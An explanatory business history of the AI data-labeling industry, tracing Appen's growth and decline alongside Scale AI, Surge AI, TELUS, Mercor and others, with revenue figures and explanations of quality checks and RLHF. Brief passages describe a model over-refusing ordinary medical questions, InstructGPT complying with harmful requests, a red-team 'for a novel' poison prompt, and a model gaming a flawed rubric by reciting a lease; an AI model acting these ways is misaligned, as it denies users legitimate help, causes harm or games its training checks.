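# Appen and its rivals in AI data labeling: Scale AI, Surge AI, TELUS, TaskUs, Sama and the expert-data firms

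## What data-labeling companies sell, and who led the trade up to 2020

Data labeling, or annotation, is paid human work that produces the examples, labels or judgments developers use to train or test AI systems. A labeler might draw a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, type out what a speaker said, or judge whether a web page answers a search query. Many developers buy this work from outside companies, which find and manage the labelers and check their work. By 2020 Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, was one of the two largest suppliers. It lost that position after the most valuable work became producing training data for large language models. These models learn from text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

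Before that change, the biggest buyers were American technology companies that ran search engines, social networks and online shops. Carmakers, banks and government agencies bought smaller amounts. Buyers received a file of finished labels or ratings and could leave the awkward work of hiring to someone else. A search engine that operates in a hundred countries needs people who live in each country and speak the language, and it may need thousands one month and very few the next. In the prospectus for its share listing, Appen (2014) said it offered work in more than 140 languages and dialects and had about 150 employees and a database of 150,000 independent contractors. Its customers could generally cancel a project with 30 days' notice.

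### One rating task from start to finish

When a person in Manila searches for "passport renewal", a search engine might return a government appointment page, a travel agency's blog post and a news story about delays. The search company wants to know how well each result serves that person.

The client first writes guidelines that define the points on a rating scale and settle awkward cases, such as a query with two meanings or a correct page that is three years old. Google publishes the guidelines for its own search raters, which are well over a hundred pages long. The client then sends the labeling company a batch of queries and results, and specifies the raters' country and language, the number of ratings per result and the deadline.

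The labeling company looks for suitable people in its database or advertises for them. Appen's contractors had to be native speakers, live in the country concerned and know how to use a computer. Candidates study the guidelines and take a qualification test, in which they typically rate results whose correct ratings are already known. Those who come close enough get access to paid work. The rater then logs in from home, reads the query, opens each result and rates it on the scale. Each rating may take a few seconds or several minutes.

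The company checks the ratings and delivers them to the client, which uses them to compare two versions of its ranking software or to train a new one. The company pays the rater by the hour or by the task and charges the client more. Appen calls the revenue left after paying its crowd workers its gross margin.

Appen took in only about 58 Australian cents per relevance judgment in 2020, before paying the rater. According to its *2020 Annual Report* (2021), contractors made 931 million of these judgments that year, and the division responsible for such work had audited revenue of A$538.2 million. The average is crude because the work varied a great deal and some of the division's revenue may have come from other services.

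### How a company checks work it cannot watch

One of three standard checks on raters' work is to mix in hidden questions whose answers the company already knows. Raters cannot tell these from ordinary questions, so the company can detect carelessness or guessing when a rater's score on them falls. Someone answering 20 yes-or-no questions at random has only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. But hidden questions need undisputed answers, so they tend to test the easy cases.

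Another check is how often raters agree on the same item. Raw agreement overstates their reliability, because two people who each answer yes or no at random with equal probability will still agree on about half the items. Statisticians therefore often use a corrected score such as Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two raters agree on 68% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A low score may mean that the raters are poor or that the guidelines are unclear, and replacing the raters will not fix unclear guidelines.

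Then there is the majority vote. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. This cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4% but takes three times as many ratings. Five such raters would reach 94.2%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure any real workforce. They also depend heavily on the raters' independence. If all three have misread the same line of the guidelines, the vote will repeat their mistake. And if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them, at 35.2%.

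All of these checks are cheap to run when answers are short and a computer can compare them. Search ratings fit that description well.

### Crowd platforms and managed workforces

A crowd platform splits work into small tasks and gives them to a large pool of remote contractors. Appen worked mainly this way, as did Lionbridge AI, a division of the Massachusetts translation company Lionbridge. A managed workforce consists of labelers whom a company employs and supervises in its own offices, much as call centers do.

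Sama and TaskUs, both founded in 2008, follow the office-based model. Leila Janah founded Sama as Samasource, a San Francisco non-profit meant to bring paid computer work to poor people. It ran labeling centers in East Africa, became a for-profit business in 2019, and announced in November 2026 that it was winding down. Bryce Maddock and Jaspar Weir founded TaskUs in California. It grew by running customer support and content moderation for technology companies, with much of its staff in the Philippines, and also took on data labeling.

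Using a crowd saves money because it involves almost no overhead. Leapforce, a Californian search-rating company that Appen bought in 2017, had 21 full-time employees, a database of more than 800,000 people and forecast revenue of US$58.0 million for that year, based on unaudited accounts, according to Appen's *Acquisition of Leapforce and Capital Raising* (2017). An office-based company pays rent, supervisors and wages even when work is slow, though it offsets some of that by locating where wages are low. Part of the crowd's saving comes from using contractors, who do not receive employees' benefits. But Appen warned investors in 2014 that former contractors in the United States sometimes claimed unemployment benefits as employees, and sometimes won.

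Crowds are also faster to assemble, especially when a client wants many languages at once. But the number of people registered is a poor guide to the number working. In 2020 Appen advertised a crowd of more than a million but paid somewhat over 70,000 in a given month. An office has to recruit and train people before it can expand, but a stable team can get better at long, fiddly jobs such as outlining every object in a street scene.

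Confidential data is easier to protect in an office, where an employer can take away phones at the door, than in a contractor's home, where nobody knows who else is looking at the screen. The crowd platforms accepted this and made exceptions to home working. Appen had five certified secure sites in the Philippines, Britain and China. Figure Eight, a crowd platform that Appen bought in 2019, used outsourcing companies under non-disclosure agreements for sensitive data.

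On-site teams have a smaller advantage over crowd platforms in quality control than it might seem. A supervisor in the room can correct a misunderstanding within the hour, while a crowd platform has to detect it through test scores and disagreement between workers. But people who sit together and learn from the same supervisor may make the same errors, which a majority vote won't correct.

### How Appen grew

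The linguist Julie Vonwiller founded Appen in Sydney, and her husband Chris, an engineer, later joined her. The company began with speech and language data, according to Appen's *30 years at the intersection of human intelligence and AI*. It collected recordings from speakers of different ages, sexes and dialects, transcribed them and compiled pronunciation dictionaries. Customers used this data to build speech recognizers.

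Appen gained its search business in 2011 by merging with Butler Hill, an American language consultancy that Lisa Braden-Harder, formerly of IBM's research laboratory, had founded in 1993. Appen told investors in its 2014 prospectus that its American business had worked with Microsoft, its leading customer, for more than 20 years. It sold shares at A$0.50 each, which valued the company at A$47.3 million, and trading began on 7 January 2015.

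Two purchases then changed Appen's size and the range of work it did. In November 2017 it agreed to pay US$80.0 million for Leapforce and a sister company, RaterLabs, which did similar work with employees instead of contractors. Leapforce rated search results, advertisements and maps, so the deal mostly expanded work Appen already did. Appen's revenue more than doubled in 2018, rising by A$198 million. Leapforce's forecast revenue for 2017, about A$76 million at the exchange rate Appen used, was well under half of that increase, so most of the increase came from new work.

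Figure Eight had a different business model. It sold annual subscriptions to software that customers used to design their own labeling jobs, choose who would do them and set the quality thresholds. Its founders had started in 2007 with experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open online marketplace for small tasks, and the company traded for years as CrowdFlower. It had nearly 200 customers, few of whom also used Appen. In March 2019 Appen agreed to buy it for US$175 million upfront and up to US$125 million more, depending on how subscriptions grew that year (Appen, 2019). Appen announced on 3 April that the purchase was complete (Appen, 2019).

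The US$300 million price often given in press accounts was the maximum. Appen expected the later payment to be US$60–80 million, but its audited cash-flow statement for 2020 shows A$39.0 million for the purchase of a subsidiary. If that was the Figure Eight payment, as seems likely, subscriptions had fallen well short of the plan.

The revenue figures below come from the same annual report and are in Australian dollars. Appen switched to reporting in US dollars in the first half of 2021, according to its *Directors' report* (2021).

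| Year | Appen's revenue and other income (A$ million) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 82.7 | Share listing, January |
| 2016 | 111.0 | |
| 2017 | 166.6 | Agreement to buy Leapforce, November |
| 2018 | 364.3 | |
| 2019 | 536.0 | Purchase of Figure Eight, April |
| 2020 | 599.9 | Record share price, August |

Appen's shares reached A$43.66 on 26 August 2020, about 87 times the price at listing. The company's reported earnings per share imply roughly 122 million shares, so it was worth about A$5.3 billion that day. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, also reports a brief peak above $5 billion. The shares began to fall almost immediately. Half-year revenue was A$306.2 million, up 25% from a year earlier but slightly below what investors had expected. The Motley Fool's *The Appen share price is down 20% in a week* (2020) reports the 20% loss.

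Appen's revenue fell to about A$294 million in the second half of the year. Appen blamed a stronger Australian dollar and the pandemic, which had cut its customers' advertising income and led them to spend less on advertising-related AI. It also said those customers were moving money into new products, where Appen's projects were still at an early stage.

### The sale of Lionbridge AI, and Appen's five customers

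Appen's closest rival, Lionbridge AI, was sold that winter. TELUS (2020), a Canadian telecommunications group, announced on 6 November that its outsourcing subsidiary, TELUS International, would buy the business for about C$1.2 billion, or US$935 million. H.I.G. Capital (2021), the investment firm that owned Lionbridge, gave the same price in US dollars, and Lionbridge (2021) confirmed that the sale closed on 31 December 2020. The deal gave TELUS International, whose main business was customer service, one of the largest crowd platforms. At its peak in August, Appen's market value had been roughly four times the sale price.

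TELUS International described Lionbridge AI, which it had bought, as one of only two labeling providers of global scale, in a notice reprinted as MarTech Series' *TELUS International Completes Acquisition Of Lionbridge AI*. TELUS had an interest in promoting its purchase, but a trade-press article, MultiLingual's *Lionbridge AI Unit Acquired by Canadian Telecom*, ranked Lionbridge AI and Appen as the two largest providers in the world. Neither source gives market shares to support this. By then, Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo had founded in 2016, was selling labeled data to developers of self-driving cars.

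Appen's lead in search rating depended on very few customers. Its five largest accounted for 82% of its forecast revenue for 2014, and Appen told investors in its prospectus that it expected growth to reduce that share. Revenue grew about sevenfold between 2015 and 2020, but the share rose to 88.2% in 2019 and 88.9% in 2020. Appen signed 136 new customers in 2020, but many of them were small.

Appen's committed revenue rose from 12% of the total in the first half of 2020 to 31% in the second. In its list of risks for 2020, the company acknowledged that its few large customers could change their AI priorities, do some of the labeling themselves or press for lower prices. But it judged its core search work "less amenable to replication by machines or insourcing", because that work needed a large and varied crowd making subjective judgments.

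## How Appen lost ground as language models changed the work, 2021 to 2024

In February 2021 Appen (2021) told investors that relevance work, such as rating search results, would remain the core of its business. Revenue peaked that year and had fallen 48% by 2024.

| Year | Revenue (US$ million) | Net profit or loss (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 413 (reported as A$599.9 million) | about 35 (reported as A$50.5 million) |
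| 2021 | 447.3 | 28.5 |
| 2022 | 388.1 | −239.1 |
| 2023 | 273.0 | −118.1 |
| 2024 | 234.3 | −20.0 |

The figures for all five years are based on audited accounts. Appen's *2023 Annual Report* gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives those for 2024. The 2021 figures appear in The Motley Fool's *Appen (ASX:APX) share price crashes 17% after FY21 guidance miss* (2022). Appen stopped reporting in Australian dollars because more than 90% of its revenue and assets were in US dollars (Appen, 2021). Stockopedia, a financial data service, gives the restated revenue for 2020, and the profit for that year is converted at the exchange rate Appen used at the time.

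Appen's net losses are a poor guide to how the business was doing because they include large non-cash write-downs. In 2022 Appen wrote US$204.3 million off the book value of its newer businesses outside China, and in 2023 US$69.2 million off the division that served its largest customers. Without these write-downs, the loss after tax grew from about US$35 million in 2022 to about US$56 million in 2023, even though the net loss halved.

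### The fall before ChatGPT

Appen's decline began with the five large American technology companies that supplied most of its revenue. In the first half of 2021, revenue from services for them fell 9.2% from a year earlier, to US$148.8 million. Appen said these customers were putting money into products unrelated to advertising and rethinking targeted advertising as privacy rules changed. Market Matters, an investment newsletter, blamed Apple's decision to let people block apps from tracking them. A much better second half lifted Appen's full-year revenue by 8%, but the company still missed its profit forecast. Its shares dropped 17% on the morning of the results, to A$7.11, 84% below their 2020 peak.

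TELUS International, a rival that already owned Lionbridge AI, then tried to buy Appen. On 26 May 2022, after press reports overnight, Appen (2022) disclosed that TELUS International had offered A$9.50 a share in cash. The offer was worth A$1.2 billion, or US$830 million, according to Reuters' *Canada's Telus abruptly walks away from $830 million offer for Australia's Appen* (2022). It was nearly 50% above the previous day's share price, and Appen's board was pressing for more.

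TELUS International withdrew the same afternoon. Appen (2022) said it had received no reasons, and that the two companies had already agreed on the wording of a confidentiality agreement. TELUS International said it had decided to walk away "after an initial evaluation" (Sagan, 2022, *Telus International reportedly walks away from A$1.2B acquisition*). Appen had not yet shared any confidential information, so its private accounts can't have put the buyer off. But when Appen disclosed the offer, it also announced that revenue for the first four months of 2022 was below the previous year's and that it expected much lower earnings for the half. TELUS International did not say whether this had influenced its decision.

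Appen's revenue to the end of April 2022 plus orders in hand came to about US$297 million, up 14% on a year earlier. But in August, Appen's *Update on 1H 22 results and FY2022 outlook* (2022) warned that orders were less certain to turn into sales than in earlier years. First-half revenue had fallen 7%, and second-half revenue would fall 18%.

Slator, which covers the language industry, reported that Appen lowered its 2022 revenue forecast to US$375–395 million on 6 October and blamed lower spending by major customers and a larger share of small, low-margin projects. Revenue for the year was US$388.1 million, down US$59.2 million from 2021. ChatGPT cannot have caused this fall, because OpenAI did not release it until 30 November. The 2022 fall made up 28% of the revenue Appen lost between 2021 and 2024.

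On 15 December 2022, Appen named Armughan Ahmad as its next chief executive (Appen, 2022). He took over in January 2023 from Mark Brayan, who had run the company for more than seven years.

### From a correct label to a good answer

OpenAI built ChatGPT using a kind of labeling it had already been buying for some time. A language model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples and judgments from people.

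Suppose someone asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. A labeler writes the reply the model ought to give. This is a demonstration, and the developer trains the model to imitate thousands of them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces several replies of its own to another question, and a labeler judges which is better. From many of these preference comparisons the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The usual formula for the chance that a person will prefer reply A to reply B is:

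1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developer then adjusts the original model until its replies score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers also pay people to write red-team prompts, which are attempts to make a model misbehave. A labeler might ask how to make a poison and claim to need the answer for a novel. If the model complies, the developer can add a better reply to the training data.

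These judgments matter for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because they teach a model what to help with and what to refuse. Labelers who consistently prefer a flat refusal to the painkiller question will push the model towards refusing ordinary medical questions. If they prefer confident replies without checking the doses, they will reward dangerous mistakes. The reward model also scores new replies, so labelers' preferences affect answers to questions no labeler has seen.

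To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The resulting model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, the model it was built from.

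### Small teams and hard questions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI. It chose them with a test that included recognizing sensitive content and ranking answers much as the researchers did. The contractors supplied demonstrations and ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, with nine answers producing 36 comparisons. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Even with careful selection, two labelers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

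Surge AI won an early job of this kind from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju, Bavarian and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems with written solutions. Upwork freelancers wrote the first thousand, and OpenAI then turned to Surge AI for more. Workers solved problems that others had written, and the researchers fixed or discarded any that produced different answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems. This method suits arithmetic, where anyone can compare two final answers, but it would not work for the painkiller question, since two good replies may not share a sentence.

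Meta bought comparisons on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 of them, along with 27,540 demonstrations. Meta had set aside millions of demonstrations from other sources because a smaller number of better ones gave better results. It also found that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the data. This shows that buyers could not treat different suppliers' data as interchangeable, but Meta did not say which vendors did well, so the finding does not show where Appen would have ranked.

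Even Meta's order was small by Appen's standards. Appen's contractors made about 2.6 million relevance judgments a day in 2020, and at that rate they would have passed Meta's total in little more than half a day. The two counts don't represent equal effort, because comparing two responses takes far longer than rating a search result, but neither OpenAI nor Meta was short of people to do simple labeling.

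Appen also could not make up for weak raters by adding more of them. If people independently judge whether a difficult proof is valid, and each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%. One person who understands the proof is more useful than any number of such raters. Hidden test questions are also less useful for such work, because someone competent has to answer them first.

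### Ahmad's plan and the collapse of 2023

In Appen's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), its new chief executive, Ahmad, wrote that the company's expertise in large relevance projects was "the same as what's needed for generative AI", meaning AI that produces text or images. He added that much of Appen's revenue was already related to methods like RLHF.

Figures that Appen published later make the second claim hard to accept. Generative AI brought in only 1.6%, or about US$1.6 million, of revenue outside the Google account in the first half of 2023 (Appen, 2024). Ahmad may have been including Google's work or using a looser definition. But even if all of Google's spending had counted, generative AI would have made up roughly a quarter of revenue in that half.

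Ahmad also wanted Appen to sell complete AI products to banks, retailers and hospitals, a market he estimated to be 20 times the size of the AI data market. At the same time, the company was cutting annual costs by US$60 million, and it raised about A$90 million from shareholders in 2023. Its product development spending fell from US$41.2 million in 2022 to US$34.6 million in 2023 and US$19.6 million in 2024.

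First-half revenue fell 24% in 2023, and the shares dropped another 25% to A$1.68, Mehra reported in *Appen shares plunge after weak results, outlook*. Full-year revenue was US$115.1 million lower than in 2022. Ryan Kolln, who replaced Ahmad on 5 February 2024, gave three reasons for the decline in the 2023 report. One large customer had sharply reduced its spending on human annotation, and many others had slowed work on existing AI systems while they decided what to do about generative AI. Technology companies were also cutting costs generally.

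### Google leaves

Google told Appen on 20 January 2024 that it was ending their contract and that all work would stop by 19 March. Appen had no warning, according to its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). Google said only that the decision was part of a strategic review. The work included rating Google's search results, the kind of job Appen had considered safest.

The Google contract had brought in US$82.8 million in 2023, or 30.3% of Appen's revenue. Its gross margin was 26%, a figure that Search Engine Journal's *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024) mistakenly gave as its share of revenue. Appen kept about US$21.5 million from the contract after paying the crowd, which was 22% of the total it kept from all customers, so the contract was less profitable per dollar of revenue than the rest of the business. Appen's *Update on cost management*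 (2024) set out US$13.5 million of annual savings in response to the loss of the contract, including the closure of two North American offices.

Innodata, an American data company, made a takeover approach to Appen in early 2024, but no deal followed.

Google's departure more than accounts for the fall in Appen's revenue in 2024, but explains very little of the earlier decline. Google's spending with Appen fell by US$69.4 million that year, from US$82.8 million to about US$13.4 million. Revenue from all other customers rose 16% to US$220.9 million, according to Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025). In 2023, Google accounted for only about US$20 million of the US$115.1 million decline. Its departure in 2024 accounts for about a third of the revenue Appen lost between 2021 and 2024.

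### Testing the explanations

Appen depended on a few large customers, and they accounted for its decline in revenue. Revenue from its large American technology customers fell by about US$117 million in 2023, slightly more than the company's total decline, while revenue from everyone else grew a little. The same was true in 2022. A company with hundreds of medium-sized customers would probably have had a bad year or two instead of losing nearly half its revenue. But this dependence does not explain why the large customers spent less, and they did not all cut spending at the same time. Appen's second-largest customer spent 20% more in 2022.

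Advertising-related projects brought in too little revenue to explain Appen's decline directly, although the company mainly blamed advertising in 2022. They made up 26% of revenue from the division serving its largest customers in the first half of that year, or about US$36 million. The share had been about 25% a year earlier, so advertising work was not shrinking noticeably faster than the rest. Losing all of it would have cut revenue by about US$72 million a year, much less than the fall in 2023. Brayan argued that customers short of advertising income were also cutting other projects. That fits 2022 but is less convincing for 2023, when Scale AI and Surge AI were growing on orders from AI developers.

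Automation probably took some of the work. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman, Craswell and colleagues, 2023) described how Microsoft was using language models to rate Bing's search results. The models' labels agreed with real searchers' judgments more closely than third-party workers' labels did, and cost a fraction as much. Microsoft had once been Appen's leading customer, and in 2021 Appen had called this work hard to automate. But Appen did not name the customer that cut its human annotation in 2023, or say whether software, employees or another supplier took over the work. Appen's revenue mix doesn't show whether automation was responsible either. Relevance work and model testing made up 76% of revenue in both 2022 and 2023, so they shrank at about the same rate as everything else.

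Former employees told CNBC in September 2023 that years of weak quality control and a disjointed organization had left Appen struggling to adapt to generative AI. It is unclear from their account how much revenue Appen lost because of poor work, but its sales are consistent with a slow start. Appen had 22 developers of large language models as customers by the end of 2023, but generative AI brought in only roughly US$5 million in the second half of that year, or 6.0% of revenue excluding Google.

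Those orders grew in 2024. Generative AI reached 14.7% of revenue outside Google in the first half, and in the second half revenue outside Google was 36.1% higher than a year earlier. Very little of this growth came from the companies Ahmad had hoped to win. Revenue from ordinary businesses and governments fell 30.2% in 2024, to US$26.0 million, and Kolln acknowledged that Appen had yet to see "material traction" there. Existing technology customers who used Appen's own labeling software spent US$31.3 million, more than three times as much as in 2023. Revenue in China rose 70.7% to US$58.9 million, and by the first half of 2026 Appen was earning more from its China segment than from the rest of the world.

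## Scale AI, Surge AI and the expert-data firms, 2020 to 2026

As Appen's sales fell, younger American companies overtook it by selling training data to chatbot developers. In 2024 Scale AI reportedly took in US$870 million, nearly four times Appen's revenue, and Surge AI about US$1.2 billion. Mercor's run-rate (a recent month's or quarter's revenue, annualized) grew from US$34.6 million at the end of 2024 to more than US$2 billion by June 2026. Mercor is an expert-data firm, which recruits people with professional or academic skills to write and judge training data in their fields. Scale and Surge have moved into the same work.

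### Scale AI builds its own platforms

Scale began by labeling images for developers of self-driving cars, who need people to outline the vehicles, cyclists and lane markings in huge numbers of camera frames. It wrote its own labeling software and ran its own platform, Remotasks, for the workers. Appen had started with a crowd of workers and bought its labeling software later. When demand moved to language models, Scale added another worker platform, Outlier, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors.

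Scale at first used many contractors to do simple labeling of text and images, and gradually added better-paid people with doctorates or nursing degrees. In May 2024 it raised US$1 billion at a valuation of about US$14 billion (Goldman, 2024, *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*).

By September 2025 Scale also had a US$99 million deal with the US Army and another with the Defense Department worth up to US$100 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). It had started building finished AI applications for companies and governments too, which its interim chief executive said were bringing in US$200–300 million.

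### Surge AI charges more

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after working on content moderation and recommendations at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where he struggled to get good labels in large quantities. He started it with a couple of million dollars of his savings and took no outside investment. Contrary Research reports that the company has been profitable almost from the beginning.

Surge recruits its workers through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Applicants take tests that resemble the paid work. Surge then monitors workers with hidden questions, manual review and software that tracks their performance. It assigns more or fewer people as projects grow or shrink.

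Surge differed from Appen more in its pricing and sales approach than in these checks. It charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors and pitches directly to the researchers who will use the data. A two-hour call with a Google researcher led to a contract that grew to more than US$100 million a year. Meta spent US$150 million with Surge in 2024.

In 2022 Surge tried to justify those prices by relabeling part of GoEmotions, a Google collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion. It reported that 30% of the original labels were badly wrong. Workers in India had marked the sarcastic post "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge was advertising its own service, and the value of local raters was not news to Appen, which already recruited them.

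Surge's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the US Army and Air Force. It also supplies Chinese AI developers. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang has criticized companies that do this while also serving the American military. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, dropped Surge in 2023 and moved the work in-house. OpenAI stopped using Surge in 2025 but still buys from Mercor.

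### Mercor and the other recruiters

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha started Mercor in January 2023 to match engineers in India with startups. Scale asked Mercor for about a thousand programmers to produce coding data. When some of them complained that Scale had missed payments, Foody decided to bypass Scale and work directly with its customers, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine*.

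Mercor's software interviews each applicant by video for 20 minutes, asking about past work and setting a case study, according to *Mercor*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. Appen searched its database mainly by language and country, while Mercor searches by occupation. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counted more than five million experts in Mercor's network. As with Appen's crowd, far fewer work at any one time. Sacra's profile gave an earlier count of just over 30,000 active contractors a week.

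Three other recruiters made a similar move. Turing, founded in 2018 to place software engineers, began AI training work in 2022, when OpenAI hired it to help with a coding model. Handshake, a job site for American students and graduates, entered the business in 2025 with 18 million people already on its network. The much smaller micro1, founded in 2022, vets experts and sends them to AI labs.

### One expert task from start to finish

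A software engineer working for Mercor might check code written by a model for security flaws, then write a rubric, or scoring guide, the developer can use to grade other answers, according to Briefly's *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. Lawyers, doctors and bankers do similar work. The following example is invented to show the steps.

Suppose a lab wants its model to give sound advice to business tenants. A property lawyer writes a short lease that lets the tenant leave on 90 days' notice, sent by post. The lawyer then asks whether the tenant can leave on the date it wants if it emailed the landlord 80 days before. The lawyer's rubric gives four points for concluding that it can't, three for noticing that email doesn't count, two for working out the earliest leaving date if the tenant posts a letter today, and one for not inventing clauses. A model that gets everything right except the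 email scores seven out of ten.

A second lawyer answers the question without seeing the rubric. She points out that the lease doesn't say whether the 90 days run from posting or from delivery, so two dates are defensible. The first lawyer adds a sentence to the lease, and the second approves the new version.

The lab can now use the problem as a test, keeping it out of the training data and giving it to each new model. Or it can build a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated task in which a model practices and software checks the result. Engineers put the lease, the tenant's emails and a calendar into a mock office, where the model must find the documents, write the notice and save it. A program checks the date and method of delivery, while another model scores the advice against the rubric. The lab runs the task many times and adjusts the model towards what it did in its better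 attempts.

This reuse helps explain why labs will pay so much for an expert's time. If the two lawyers spend a combined seven hours on the problem at US$85 an hour, they cost US$595, or about 6 US cents per attempt over 10,000 attempts, before computing costs and the vendor's share. An Appen relevance judgment scored one search result once. But the lab also reuses any mistake in the rubric. If the rubric awards points for mentioning the postal clause and takes none off for irrelevant advice, a model can learn to recite the whole lease.

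Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than US$1 billion on environments in a single year, according to Contrary Research. Surge had a team building them by September 2025 and was marketing them as its biggest product by August 2026. In July 2026 Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice on.

Foody had personally invested in Deeptune that March, and he said buying the company later was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. Public reporting has not established whether Mercor's board reviewed his stake before the purchase, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

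### What the work pays

The hourly rates below are in US dollars. The two for Scale come from *Mercor*, in the Substack newsletter selinasstack, and are less well documented than the others.

| Work | Pay per hour (US$) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labeling in lower-income countries | About 5 | Contrary Research |
| Scale, general work in the United States | About 20 | selinasstack |
| DataAnnotation, general work | 25–50 | Contrary Research |
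| DataAnnotation, engineering, law, medicine and finance | 75–150 | Contrary Research |
| Mercor, average for experts | Above 85 | Sacra |
| Scale, some experts | Up to 150 | selinasstack |

DataAnnotation advertised its rates in August 2026, and what people earn may differ. The US$5 figure is a generalization about many countries with different living costs. Contractors also earn nothing when a project has no work, so even US$150 an hour may not provide a good annual income.

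### Meta buys almost half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay US$14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which valued the company at about US$29 billion, roughly double its valuation a year earlier. The shares were non-voting, and Scale planned to pay some of the money to its existing shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Wang, then Scale's chief executive, left to lead a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, replaced him as interim chief executive.

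Within days of the Meta deal, five people told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and had already spoken to Scale's rivals (Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). Google had intended to spend about US$200 million with Scale in 2025. It spent US$150 million in 2024, according to Verdict, which cited the same Reuters reporting. That was about 17% of Scale's reported revenue.

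These customers had reason to worry, because a labeling vendor learns a lot about the companies it works for. To collect preference comparisons, a lab may have to show labelers answers from an unreleased model. Its orders also hint at its plans. A sudden request for thousands of spreadsheet problems, for example, suggests that the lab is building an agent for office work. Labs also hand over test questions and product roadmaps, according to Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*. Storyboard18, citing Reuters, reported that rival companies feared exposing their research priorities to Meta. Even if a contract barred Scale from sharing files, Wang would still know what he had learned while running the company.

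OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that customers left because of Meta. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said just after the deal that OpenAI intended to keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work, but said this had begun before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI wanted more specialized expertise. OpenAI also dropped Surge in 2025, even though no competitor owned a share of it.

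### Scale after the deal

Scale laid off about 200 employees in July 2025, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, Droege blamed excessive bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report. Scale still had plenty of money and planned to hire for its business and government divisions later in the year, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*.

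In September Droege told Axios that Scale had grown every month since the deal and that its data business was still "very, very large". He gave no monthly figures. Growth in applications, or larger orders from Meta, could have made up for the work other labs took away.

Scale has since moved further towards applications. Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became its chief executive on 10 August 2026. Scale expects its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). It named the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, among its new customers.

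Scale AI (2026) also identified Wang as chairman of its board. He is Meta's chief AI officer too, so the conflict of interest that worried Scale's customers remains even though Meta has no voting shares.

In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable models. It said it was restructuring the team and would continue to invest in that business. Faisal (2026), citing Business Insider in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, listed OpenAI and Google among the labs the team works with. If that list is current, either the two companies never fully stopped working with Scale or some of the work came back. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), published the same week, named Meta as a customer but no other frontier lab.

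### Leaks and lawsuits

Independent vendors can also expose customers' secrets. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source software library, and hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely, and five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal data. Mercor said the impact was "very limited", and Foody pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed, according to The Next Web.

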